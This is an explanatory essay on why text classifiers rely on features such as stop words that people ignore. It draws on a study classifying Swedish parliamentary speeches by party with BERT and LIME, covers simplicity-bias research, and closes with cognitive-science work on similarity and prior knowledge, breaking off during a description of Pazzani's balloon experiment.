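# How machine pattern recognition differs from human judgement, and why models use features people ignore

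## What people and models used to tell two Swedish parties apart

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. It learns from examples already labelled with the right class. A feature is any property of a text that a model or a person can use to choose the class, and the simplest kind is the presence of a particular word. People who sort the same texts use their knowledge of the world and look for words whose link to the answer they can understand. A classifier's training does not require the link to be understandable. If one group of authors writes "also" a little more often than another, a classifier can use the word to help tell the groups apart, even when nobody can explain the difference.

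Researchers disagree about whether such features are accidents of the data or real signals that people overlook. A study of speeches in the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, illustrates much of this disagreement. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to tell speeches by the Social Democrats, the main party of the left, from speeches by the Moderates, the main party of the right. They also gave the task to two people and examined which words the better classifier relied on.

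### The speeches and the words in them

In *The Riksdag's open data*, Rødven-Eide published a collection of all parliamentary debates from the sessions 1993/94 to 2017/18. Saynova and her co-authors used 104,842 speeches by Social Democrats and 62,160 by Moderates from this collection. Speakers in a debate often name their opponents, which gives their own party away, so they blanked party names and words that an automatic tagger had marked as terms for people on the political spectrum. They wanted to make the task non-trivial and did not try to remove every mention. Some of the remaining mentions were later among the strongest features.

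The researchers also dropped speeches of fewer than 50 words, which tended to be purely procedural, and discarded Social Democratic speeches until the two parties had equal numbers. This left 108,169 speeches for training, 12,019 for testing and a validation set of 2,000 for the work on explanations.

The study relies on a distinction between content words, function words and stop words. A content word has a meaning of its own outside the sentence and is usually a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, such as "unemployment". A function word, such as "the" or "of", mainly expresses grammatical relations. "Stop word" is a looser term for a very frequent word that carries little or no information for the task at hand. Most function words are stop words, but which other words count depends on the subject matter. "Talman", the title of the Speaker of the Riksdag, is a noun, but it belongs to the procedural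 language of every debate and so works as a stop word there. Calling a word a stop word presumes that it is uninformative, but if its frequency differs between the parties, it does carry some information for this task.

### How well the annotators and the classifiers did

The two annotators each judged 100 speeches. One gave the right party for 58 of them and the other for 56.

The simpler of the two classifiers was a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight towards one party or the other and adds up the weights. It classified 76.94 percent of speeches correctly. The other was BERT, a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. The researchers took a version that the National Library of Sweden had trained on Swedish text and trained it further on the speeches. BERT classified 78.44 percent of speeches correctly on the test set and 79.95 percent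 on the validation set.

Word order added little. The logistic regression's accuracy fell to 73.19 percent when it used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, and to 69.39 percent with triples. Combining single words, pairs and triples gave 76.93 percent, no better than single words alone, which used a third as many features. BERT's 1.5-point lead in accuracy amounts to about 180 of 12,019 speeches. On F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses, BERT had 76.66 and the logistic regression 76.80. BERT's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) may have held it back, because longer speeches were cut off at that point. Even so, most of the usable difference between the parties seems to lie in which single words their members say.

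A hundred speeches are a small sample for measuring human accuracy. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 67 percent for the first annotator and from about 46 to 65 percent for the second, so both include 50 percent, the score expected from random guessing. That baseline may be too low. The hundred speeches came from the original collection, in which Social Democrats gave 63 percent of the speeches, but the paper does not report the balance of the sample. If the balance was the same, a person who answered "Social Democrat" every time would have scored about 63 percent, higher than both annotators. Sampling error in the human scores cannot explain the gap to the classifiers, since both intervals end more than ten points below BERT's test score.

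Saynova and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 between the two annotators, which they take as a sign that the task was hard. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for full agreement. If each annotator named the two parties about equally often, a kappa of 0.4 means that they gave the same answer on about 70 speeches, with both right on about 42 and both wrong on about 28. Two people with the same scores but unrelated errors would have agreed on only about 51. The annotators therefore seem to have shared an idea of what each party sounds like, but when they agreed, they were right only 60 percent of the time.

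Nobody recorded what that idea was. The paper suggests that the annotators may have looked primarily for clues about policy. Such clues may be scarce in this material. Swedish parties need coalitions to reach a majority, and Saynova (2025) argues in her doctoral thesis, *Fact and Ideology in the Machine*, that this may make their views less polarised and the differences between their texts smaller.

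The comparison was also uneven. BERT learned from 108,169 labelled speeches. The paper reports no practice examples for the annotators, and a person who never sees the right answers cannot learn that one party says "also" more often. Blanking out names may also have hurt the annotators, because most people would first use references to an opponent, but it is unclear from the paper whether they read the speeches before or after that step. The scores therefore show that two unpractised readers did much worse than a trained classifier, but not how much of the gap practice would close.

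### How LIME scores the words of one speech

The weights of a logistic regression are the model itself, so anyone can read them directly, without a separate explanation method. The predictive words included "sjuka" (sick), "arbetslösa" (unemployed) and "arbetslinjen" (the employment line, a Moderate catchphrase), as well as "det" (the), "också" (also) and "synnerhet" (as in "in particular"). This is the most direct evidence in the study that a classifier can benefit from stop words.

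BERT has no such list. A person could in principle trace its calculations, but there are too many to follow. The researchers therefore used feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They chose LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. For a given text, LIME builds a simple model that gives nearly the same answers as the classifier on similar texts, and the user then reads the simple model.

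*Text Representations and Explainability for Political Science Applications* (Saynova, 2023) gives the settings for the Riksdag speeches, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) sets out the mathematics. For one speech with d distinct words, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a random number s between 1 and d. Pick s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each. Repeat this 5,000 times, which gives 5,000 damaged copies of the speech.
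2. Run BERT on each copy and record y, the probability that it assigns to one of the parties.
3. Give each copy a weight π according to how much of the original is left:

   π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν² )

The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls, and its default value is 0.25. At that value, a copy missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, a copy missing half has 0.50, and a copy missing nine tenths has 0.02. Each copy is represented by a row z, with a one for each word that is present and a zero for each that is missing. The coefficients β are then chosen to minimize the weighted error Σ π(y − β·z)², with a mild penalty on large coefficients.

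The explanation consists of the words' coefficients. If the probability of "Moderate" drops whenever "skattehöjningar" (tax increases) is missing, regardless of which other words are missing, that word gets a positive coefficient for the Moderates. A word with a negative coefficient for one party counts as evidence for the other.

Two studies support LIME's accuracy, but they tested it on simple or linear models, and BERT is neither. Ribeiro and colleagues used simple classifiers that relied on at most ten known features for any text, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for a linear model, the coefficient LIME gives a word comes close to the model's own weight for it, multiplied by a measure of how frequent the word is in the text and how rare it is elsewhere. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee that 5,000 copies are enough also weakens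 quickly as the number of distinct words grows, and a parliamentary speech can have several hundred.

LIME's explanations also depend on its bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also finds sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits its local model. A single coefficient for a word such as "och" (and) is therefore weak evidence.

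*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compares LIME with eight other ways of picking out words or phrases, and warns against grading explanations by their overlap with words that human experts picked. When LIME lists a word that no person would have chosen, the explanation method may be poor, the model may be inaccurate, or the model may reason differently from people. The dispute over unfamiliar features concerns the last of these, and the other two have to be ruled out first.

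### From single speeches to a whole party

LIME explains one speech at a time, but a political scientist wants to know what distinguishes a whole party. Saynova and colleagues ran LIME on the validation speeches and kept the ten highest-scoring words for each. They assigned each word to the party its coefficient favoured, then removed words that appeared in only one or two speeches. This left 1,334 words for the Social Democrats and 1,456 for the Moderates, with political terms and grammatical words mixed together. These were too many for a person to make sense of, so the researchers tried two ways of sorting them.

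One measure is a normalised score, which is the sum of a word's LIME scores over all speeches divided by the number of times the word occurs in the validation set. A rare word ranks high if it matters whenever it occurs, and a common word ranks low unless it contributes nearly every time.

The other method scores the words on the completed lists using word embeddings instead of LIME scores. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of general Swedish text, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the words on a party's list differ most, and each word's position along that direction becomes its score. The researchers expected political terms to cluster at one end because they appear in distinctive contexts in general text, and they found this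 pattern on both lists.

| Ordering | Social Democrats | Moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised score, top | överläggningen (the deliberation), moderatledda (Moderate-led), kd (the Christian Democrats), skattesänkningarna (the tax cuts), borgarna (the bourgeois parties) | vänsterregering (left-wing government), fattigdomsbekämpning (poverty alleviation), bidragsberoende (benefits dependency), fridens (of peace), arbetsföra (able to work) |
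| Normalised score, bottom | har (have), av (of), för (for) | som (as), ett (one), en (one) |
| PCA, top | budgetpropositionen (the budget bill), arbetsmarknadspolitik (labour market policy), samlingspartiet (part of the Moderates' full name), ungdomsarbetslösheten (youth unemployment), skattesänkningar (tax cuts) | utgiftsområde (expenditure area), budgetpropositionen (the budget bill), jobbskatteavdrag (employment tax credit), arbetslöshetsförsäkringen (unemployment insurance), skattehöjningar (tax increases) |
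| PCA, bottom | tillsammans (together), u, dam (lady) | högkvalitativa (high quality), vackra (beautiful), klassiska (classic) |

The top words include terms about taxes and employment, which the paper identifies as the main division between left and right in Sweden. But three of the five top Social Democratic words by normalised score, "moderatledda", "kd" and "borgarna", refer to political opponents, as does the top Moderate word. These references are remnants of a cue that the researchers had tried to remove.

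"Tax cuts" points to the Social Democrats and "tax increases" to the Moderates, the reverse of what each party stands for, presumably because members often talk about the policies they attack. A reader who knows Swedish politics can work that out, but not from the words and their scores alone, and a reader who took "tax cuts" as a sign of the right would be wrong.

LIME's restriction to single words adds to the difficulty. "The budget bill" ranks near the top for both parties, and the authors think this is most likely because the parties mention it in different contexts, which a single-word feature cannot express. Their method therefore prints the 20 words before and after each occurrence of a term. In the excerpts for "labour market policy", Social Democrats call for more measures and for supporting people who need it, which fits the party's known position. This step again relies on a person's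 background knowledge, since someone has to read the passages and judge whether they sound like Social Democrats.

Ribeiro and colleagues had offered a summary of their own, SP-LIME (the letters stand for "submodular pick"), which presents a small set of typical texts with their explanations. It first gives every word j a global importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute LIME scores over all n texts:

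I = √( |W₁| + |W₂| + … + |Wₙ| )

It then picks the text whose explanation has the highest total word importance. After that, it repeatedly adds the text that contributes the most importance from words not yet covered, until the set is full.

Saynova and colleagues applied this to BERT and asked for 20 speeches. In the explanation of the first speech, eight of the ten words were "är" (is), "det", "som", "den", "vi" (we), "att" (to), "du" (you) and capitalised "Vi". The other two, "NATO membership" and "the coalition government", had political content.

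The formula accounts for much of this. In an invented example, a function word scores 0.01 in each of 1,000 speeches, for a sum of 10, and a policy term scores 0.2 in each of 20 speeches, for a sum of 4. SP-LIME ranks the function word higher, although the policy term mattered twenty times as much wherever it appeared. If the function word occurs 10,000 times in those speeches and the policy term 25 times, their normalised scores are 0.001 and 0.16, which reverses the order. The picking rule also explains why more political vocabulary ("deregulations", "the long-term unemployed") appears at ranks 12 and 16. Once the first few speeches have covered the frequent words, further speeches gain nothing by containing them.

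*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) makes a more serious criticism, that local scores are noisy and a word like "the" can get a high total from noise alone, even if it is irrelevant to the model. SP-LIME has this problem because it adds absolute values, so errors in opposite directions add up when they might otherwise have cancelled out. A stop word at the top of an SP-LIME summary is therefore weak evidence that the classifier used it.

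But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020) compares ordinary classifiers of film reviews with classifiers that also learn each word's importance to the task during training. LIME picked words such as "plot", "of" and "to" for the ordinary classifiers, and words of praise and blame for the others. Only words of praise and blame topped a summed global ranking for the second kind. Both kinds classified the same reviews, containing the same common words, so part of the difference must come from the models. This result and the weights of the logistic regression make it likely that BERT did use stop words to tell the parties apart, though the Swedish study gives no reliable measure of how much.

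The sorted lists cannot provide that measure either, because dividing by frequency pushes common words down no matter how BERT used them. This makes the lists easier for a political scientist to use but less complete as a record of the model, which reflects a tension between what people find plausible and what is faithful to the model.

### Accuracy and political vocabulary

BERT was more often right when political words outweighed general ones in its explanation. To measure this, the PCA positions of the ten words in the explanation were added up for each validation speech, with a positive sum meaning that political words outweighed general ones. The sum was positive for 211 speeches, and BERT classified 186 of them (88.15 percent) correctly. Of the other 1,789 speeches, it classified 1,413 (78.98 percent) correctly.

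The gap is 9.2 points. Its standard error is

√( 0.8815 × 0.1185 / 211 + 0.7898 × 0.2102 / 1,789 ) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 4.4 to 13.9. If the two groups did not differ at all, a gap this large would arise in about two samples in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the speeches are independent of one another. Speeches by the same member or from the same debate resemble each other, so the true interval is wider, but the difference is probably real.

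The cause is less clear, and the paper reports only a correlation. Speeches about taxes and unemployment may be easier for any judge, because the parties differ most on those subjects. Names left in the speeches may also have helped. "Samlingspartiet" ranks third on the political end of the Social Democratic list, and a speech that contains it is likely both to fall into the political group and to be easy for BERT. Repeating the comparison without such words would show how much of the 9 points they explain.

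Nearly nine in ten speeches had explanations dominated by general vocabulary, and BERT classified 79 percent of them correctly, about 20 points above the annotators' scores on their own sample. These speeches make up 88 percent of BERT's correct answers on the validation set, so explanations dominated by the words a political scientist would choose account for only a small part of its success. General vocabulary includes words such as "beautiful" and "lady" as well as stop words, because all of these fall at the bottom of the PCA ordering, and an explanation with a negative sum can also include a political term or two.

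The classifier may have succeeded by learning to recognise individual speakers, which would make its success much less interesting. The paper warns that patterns in stop words may come from a few members who speak very often, and may reveal little about their parties. Suppose a Moderate with hundreds of speeches in the collection often says "in particular". The phrase then predicts "Moderate" in the training speeches, and because the paper reports no division of the data by speaker, it could predict "Moderate" just as well in test speeches by the same member. The reported accuracy cannot show whether the classifier learned one member's habit or one that the whole party shares. That would require testing it on speakers who were not in the training data.

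### A hypothesis in two parts

According to Saynova and colleagues, people and models use different features of the same text because people have background knowledge that the model lacks, while the model can detect statistical signals too small for people to notice. In her doctoral thesis, Saynova gives the example that a person may call a text right-leaning because it asks for lower taxes, while a model gives weight to "the" and "and" because the parties use them at slightly different rates. She considers both patterns valid from a modelling point of view, but says political knowledge can explain only the first.

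The Riksdag results are consistent with this account but do not test it. The study did not record which features the annotators used, and BERT had already been trained on a large amount of Swedish text before it processed any of the speeches, so it is unclear how much background knowledge it lacked. The logistic regression results confirm that words like "also" can help a classifier. They do not show whether people could use such words too, because the two annotators never had the chance to learn these patterns.

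## How a classifier adds up small differences in word frequency

A classifier can learn from a word like "also" because its training needs only word counts and the right answers. One such word is almost useless for judging a speech, but the classifier can add up the evidence from hundreds of them. Logistic regression, the simpler of the two Riksdag classifiers, shows how this works.

### From word counts to a probability

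Suppose a speech contains the n words of the vocabulary x₁, x₂, … xₙ times. Logistic regression multiplies each count by that word's weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

   z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The score z can be any number. The logistic function turns it into the probability p that the speech comes from party A and not from party B:

   p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives 50 percent, a score of 2 gives 88 percent and a score of −2 gives 12 percent.

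Training searches for the weights that give the lowest average loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's probabilities are. For one speech, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct party. The loss is 0.11 if q is 90 percent, 0.69 if q is 50 percent and 2.30 if q is 10 percent.

These formulas don't use the meanings of the words or the party names. If someone replaced each word with its own random string throughout the collection, training would produce the same weights and predictions. In the survey *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani assumes that the classes are "just symbolic labels" and that the classifier has no outside knowledge about them.

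### Why frequent words get large updates early

Training usually starts with weights at or near zero and corrects them in small steps. With y = 1 for a speech from party A and y = 0 for one from party B, the correction to the weight of word j is

   wⱼ ← wⱼ − η (p − y) xⱼ

where η is a small step size. The term (p − y) is the error in the prediction and is the same for every word in the speech. The count xⱼ decides how much each weight moves. A word that occurs four times moves its weight four times as far as a word that occurs once, and a word that does not occur leaves its weight unchanged.

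In an invented example, a function word occurs 2.0 times per speech in party A and 1.6 times in party B, while a policy term occurs once in every hundred speeches by party A and once in every thousand by party B. When all weights are zero, every prediction is 50 percent, and the average correction to a word's weight over equal numbers of speeches is η/4 times the difference between the parties' mean counts, where η is the learning rate. The difference is 0.4 for the function word and 0.009 for the policy term, so the function word's weight changes about 44 times as much.

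The policy term is much better evidence when it appears. Its ideal weight is about 2.3, the logarithm of ten to one, compared with 0.22 for the function word. But in 108,000 speeches, the policy term would appear in about 600 and the function word in about 90,000. A classifier that used only the policy term would be right 50.45 percent of the time, because it would have to guess on nearly every speech.

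With enough training, the policy term's weight overtakes the function word's. In practice, penalizing large weights or stopping training early often keeps the weights of rare words below their ideal values.

Many text classifiers replace raw counts with TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which favours words that occur in few texts. In the standard version that Sebastiani gives, each count is multiplied by

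   ln( number of training texts / number of training texts that contain the word )

The function word occurs in 83 percent of speeches, so its multiplier is 0.18, while the policy term's multiplier is 5.2. With these multipliers, the first corrections differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 44.

After this rescaling, the classifier can still use the function word's information by giving the word a larger weight to make up for its small multiplier. The weight would have to be 5.4 times as large, and a penalty on squared weights would then be 29 times as large for that word. TF-IDF therefore makes the classifier less likely to rely on function words but doesn't prevent it. The multiplier also depends only on how many texts contain a word, so a word found in every speech gets a multiplier of zero, even if one party uses it twice as often as the other.

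Removing stop words deletes their counts, so training cannot recover them. Sebastiani reports that researchers almost always removed function words before classifying texts by topic, but considers this inappropriate for identifying authors. Someone also has to choose to remove stop words. By default, *TfidfVectorizer*, a tool in the widely used programming library scikit-learn, applies TF-IDF but leaves stop words in.

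### Thirty weak words

The function word from the example is a poor predictor of party on its own. If its counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate, the best rule is to answer "party A" when the word occurs at least twice. This rule correctly classifies 59.4 percent of party A's speeches and 52.5 percent of party B's, or 56 percent overall.

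If thirty words have these same frequencies and vary independently within each party, together they occur 60 times in an average speech by party A and 48 times in one by party B. The best rule is to answer "party A" when the total is 54 or more. The standard deviation of the total, its typical distance from the average, is about 7.3, so the cut-off lies 0.82 standard deviations from each party's average and the rule is right about 79 percent of the time.

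Independence is a generous assumption, since long speeches contain more of almost every function word. If each pair of words has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the total grows by a factor of

   1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45

and the standard deviation rises from 7.3 to 11.5. The parties' averages are as far apart as before, but the cut-off is now only 0.52 standard deviations from each, and accuracy falls to about 70 percent. Thirty words with this slight correlation are worth about twelve independent ones.

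| Number of words | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 30 | 79% | 70% |
| 100 | 93% | 73% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 75% |

The loss of accuracy is this large because all thirty words favour the same party. If fifteen favoured each party, a long speech would raise both totals, the difference between them would change little, and accuracy would return to about 80 percent. O'Connor (2020) explains in *Logistic Regression Classifiers* that logistic regression learns all weights jointly and so does not count correlated features twice. In the example where all thirty words favour party A, joint training would lower each weight from 0.22 to about 0.09, so a speech with many of these words would not get too extreme a probability.

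### Fifty speeches and 54,000 speeches

The Riksdag classifiers learned from about 54,000 speeches per party. Whether that is enough to detect a difference of 0.4 occurrences per speech depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For n speeches per party, it is

   √( (2.0 + 1.6) / n )

With 54,000 speeches per party, the standard error is 0.0082, so the difference is 49 standard errors from zero. With 50 per party, the standard error rises to 0.27 and the difference is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, less than the two or so that statisticians commonly require before they rule out chance.

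A person who read 50 labelled speeches from each party and counted the word perfectly would therefore have weak evidence at best. In about 7 percent of such samples, party B would appear to use the word more. That person would also not know which word to count. Among 1,000 words that both parties use equally often, more than 130 would show a gap of at least 1.5 standard errors by chance.

A classifier trained on the same hundred speeches would face the same problem, so this part of the gap between people and models comes from how much evidence each has seen. Applying the rule is much easier than finding it. A person with a list of the thirty independent words could count them in a new speech, compare the total with 54, and be right 79 percent of the time without understanding why the rule works.

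### What changes in a neural network

Stanford University's lecture slides *Logistic Regression* present the method as the foundation of neural networks. A network like BERT also ends by turning a weighted sum into a probability, but instead of word counts, it sums features that earlier layers compute from the text. Training adjusts those layers too.

BERT's features can combine words and depend on context. Logistic regression on single words gives "also" the same weight in "we also propose" and in "not only expensive but also unfair". BERT represents the two occurrences differently, so its prediction can depend on one and not the other. LIME may still highlight only "also" when the useful feature was the whole construction. On the Riksdag speeches, however, BERT gained only 1.5 points from this flexibility.

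Language models appear to learn general patterns before they learn how particular words are used. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked GPT-2 small, an early language model, during training. When the model learned a construction, it first treated words according to their class and only later according to how each one is used.

Frequency still matters in these networks. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied the transformer, the type of network to which BERT and GPT-2 belong. They proved that in a simplified transformer that learns to predict the next word, the output weight linking word i to word j is at first roughly proportional to

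   P(i) × ( P(j | i) − 1/V )

Here P(i) is the frequency of word i, P(j | i) is the probability that word j comes directly after it, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Because P(i) multiplies the whole expression, links from frequent words grow fastest, much as the weights of frequent words do in logistic regression. The proof covers only the early steps of training, but the learned weights stayed close to the formulas for longer.

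In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found the corresponding pattern in two much larger models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. The embeddings of the hundred most frequent words settled into their final arrangement first. Each occurrence changed a frequent word's embedding less than a rare word's, so frequent words settled early because of how often they occurred in training. Function words also settled before content words, but Papadimitriou and Prince could not separate the effect of grammatical function from that of frequency.

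### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple models. Researchers had used it to explain why neural networks do well on new data, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also do harm. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes using only that feature.

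In one of their artificial datasets, each example had 50 features. A single cut-off on one feature separated the classes perfectly. Each of the other 49 could also separate them perfectly, but needed four cut-offs because the classes alternated in five bands. The researchers then shuffled the values of some features across examples, which breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the other 49 made no difference. The networks relied on the simple feature alone even when added noise limited its accuracy to 95 percent and the other 49 were still perfect.

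By this measure, the frequency of a function word is the simplest kind of feature, because using it takes only one cut-off. "Tax cuts" is harder to use well, because the right answer depends on whether the speaker is defending or attacking them.

Researchers dispute whether networks ignore complex features as completely as Shah and colleagues found. Some of their experiments used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the networks' predictions depended only on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this test by examining the strongest components of the networks' weights, and finds that the networks generally do learn features of the photograph. The two results are compatible if a network can learn a feature that has little influence on its final answer.

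It is also unclear how far such results extend to ordinary text. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the several definitions of "simple" are not equivalent.

One of these definitions concerns the statistics of the data. According to research reviewed in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), networks first learn differences between the classes' averages, then how features vary together, and later more complicated patterns. The first correction in logistic regression also depends only on the difference between averages. But the paper raises the possibility that networks actually favour frequent patterns, which may just happen to be simple in most data.

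*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that word frequency affects a model's answers. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models chose the country that had appeared more often in their training text. Later they favoured whichever country came first, or last, in the question, and finally they chose the correct one. When the researchers changed the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the first phase became much weaker. The phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every phase appeared in every task. The small models never entirely lost their preference for common names, and they remained more accurate when the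 right answer was the more common name.

The amount of data also affects which features a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe training as a search for the model with the lowest total cost in bits:

   cost = L + N × D

L is the length of the model's description, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. With few examples, L matters most and a simple feature is best. With many examples, a complex feature can save more bits than its longer description adds. The researchers tested this on images of digits, where colour was a simple but unreliable clue and shape was a more complex one. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features closely matched the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 across all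 their tests.

A weakly predictive word can also be worth including. The function word from the example saves about 0.016 bits per speech, or roughly 1,700 bits over 108,000 speeches, far more than it takes to describe one weight. Words save less when the information they carry overlaps. Marty and colleagues caution that their theory treats features as separate alternatives, whereas a network may blend them when many are partly useful. Text usually has many partly useful features.

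People also have a simplicity bias. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned by trial and error to sort pictures of bugs. Most of the pictures followed a rule about a single feature. Both the participants and networks trained on the same pictures in the same order showed the bias, so a preference for simple rules does not by itself distinguish people from models. But a classifier is given word counts that a reader would have to stop and work out.

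### Why a strong link may not last

A difference of 49 standard errors is almost certainly real in the population of speeches from which the sample came. It could reflect a lasting difference between the parties, the habits of a few frequent speakers, or a change in how clerks transcribed debates while one party held more of the speaking time. The counts and labels would be the same in each case, so the loss and the weights would be too.

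Suppose someone uses the classifier with thirty independent words in a new parliament, where the words are about as common overall. If all thirty differences in frequency persist, it is still right 79 percent of the time. If fifteen disappear, its accuracy falls to about 66 percent, and if fifteen reverse, it does no better than chance.

Collecting more speeches from the original source would not reveal which of these will happen, and it can make the problem worse. In another of Marty and colleagues' tests, the digit images carried small watermarks specific to the sources of the training images. The watermarks were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, which would also have worked on images from elsewhere, but switched to the watermarks when they had more data from the same sources.

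## How people use background knowledge to decide which features matter

A classifier's training data can show that one party says "also" more often than another, but not why. People already have beliefs about what the parties want and how politicians argue, so they know which words to look for before they read any labelled speeches.

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that people need background knowledge to form categories. They rejected the idea that similarity alone holds a category together. Prototype theory is one version of that idea. It holds that people store the typical features of a category and check how well a new object matches them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, people on this view acquire prototypes by simple statistical association. A text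 classifier learns in much the same way.

Murphy and Medin argued that similarity is undefined until someone decides which features count. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kg, both weigh less than 10,001 kg, both take up space, and neither can hear well. Their similarities and differences are both endless. Giving some features more weight than others solves this, but the choice of weights then needs an explanation, because it determines which things are similar. If stripes get enough weight, a zebra is more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse.

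They argued that the weights come from people's theories of the world, meaning loose sets of causal beliefs. If a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, the other guests may conclude that he is drunk. Few of them would list "jumps into pools with clothes on" as a feature of drunk people, but they put him in that category because being drunk would explain what he did.

### What three birds have in common

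Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that counting shared properties cannot establish which things are more alike. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling because, by that count, a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Take a male swan, a female swan and a male duckling, and describe them only by whether they are white and whether they are male. The two swans share a property, being white, while the female swan and the duckling share neither. But "white" and "male" can also be combined using "and", "or" and "not". This gives eight properties that differ in which of the three birds have them:

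| Property | Male swan | Female swan | Male duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and male | yes | no | no |
| White and female | no | yes | no |
| Not white | no | no | yes |
| White | yes | yes | no |
| Male | yes | no | yes |
| White or male, but not both | no | yes | yes |
| White or male, or both | yes | yes | yes |
| White and not white | no | no | no |

Every pair of birds now shares exactly two properties. The swans share "white" and "white or male, or both". The female swan and the duckling share "white or male, or both" and "white or male, but not both".

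Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, gives the general proof. Suppose there are n fully specific descriptions, exactly one of which fits each thing. Joining any selection of them with "or" gives a property, so there are 2ⁿ properties in total. Two things with different descriptions share the properties whose selection includes both descriptions, and there are 2ⁿ⁻² of those. Another 2ⁿ⁻² belong only to the first thing and 2ⁿ⁻² only to the second. The share of properties they have in common is therefore

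   2ⁿ⁻² / (2ⁿ⁻² + 2ⁿ⁻² + 2ⁿ⁻²) = 1/3

for every pair, as long as n is finite.

Whether a property such as "white or male, but not both" looks contrived depends on the vocabulary. Suppose a language has the word "mot" for birds that are either white and male or neither white nor male. Its speakers could define "male" as "white and mot, or neither white nor mot", and to them "male" would be the contrived property. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" covers green things examined before some date and blue things not examined by then. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats "grue" and his own ugly duckling theorem as examples of a relativity that comes from logic and language.

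Another possible solution is to count only the properties that similar things share, but Quine (1969) pointed out that deciding what counts as a property in that sense is hardly easier than defining similarity. Blumson also shows that several ways of shortening the list of properties fail. Removing the properties that nothing has leaves the resemblance at one third. If only fully specific descriptions are kept, no two distinguishable things share any, so every pair has a resemblance of zero.

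He concludes that properties need weights that reflect how natural or important they are. If "white" has a weight of 3 in the bird example and every other property has a weight of 1, the swans share 4 of the 8 points that either of them has, so their resemblance is 0.5. The duckling shares 2 of 8 points with each swan, a resemblance of 0.25.

The theorem allows the weights to come from sources other than human theories. A classifier can learn them from labelled examples once a programmer has decided what to count, such as single words. People, however, have some of their weights before they see the first example, which matters most when examples are few.

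### Learning about balloons

In *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition*, Pazzani (1990) measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a concept. Participants looked through an album of photographs, each showing an adult or a child either stretching a balloon or dipping it in water. The balloon was small or large, and yellow or purple. The instructions were the same for everyone except for one line, which asked some participants to predict whether the person would manage to inflate the balloon and others to decide whether the page was an example of an "alpha", a meaningless word.

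After each guess, participants turned the page over to see the answer. They stopped after six correct guesses in a row or fifty pages. The first experiment had 88 students in four groups, and the table gives the average trial number of their last mistake.

| Rule to learn | "Alpha" | Inflating the balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| Adult, or stretched balloon | 30.8 | 9.4 |

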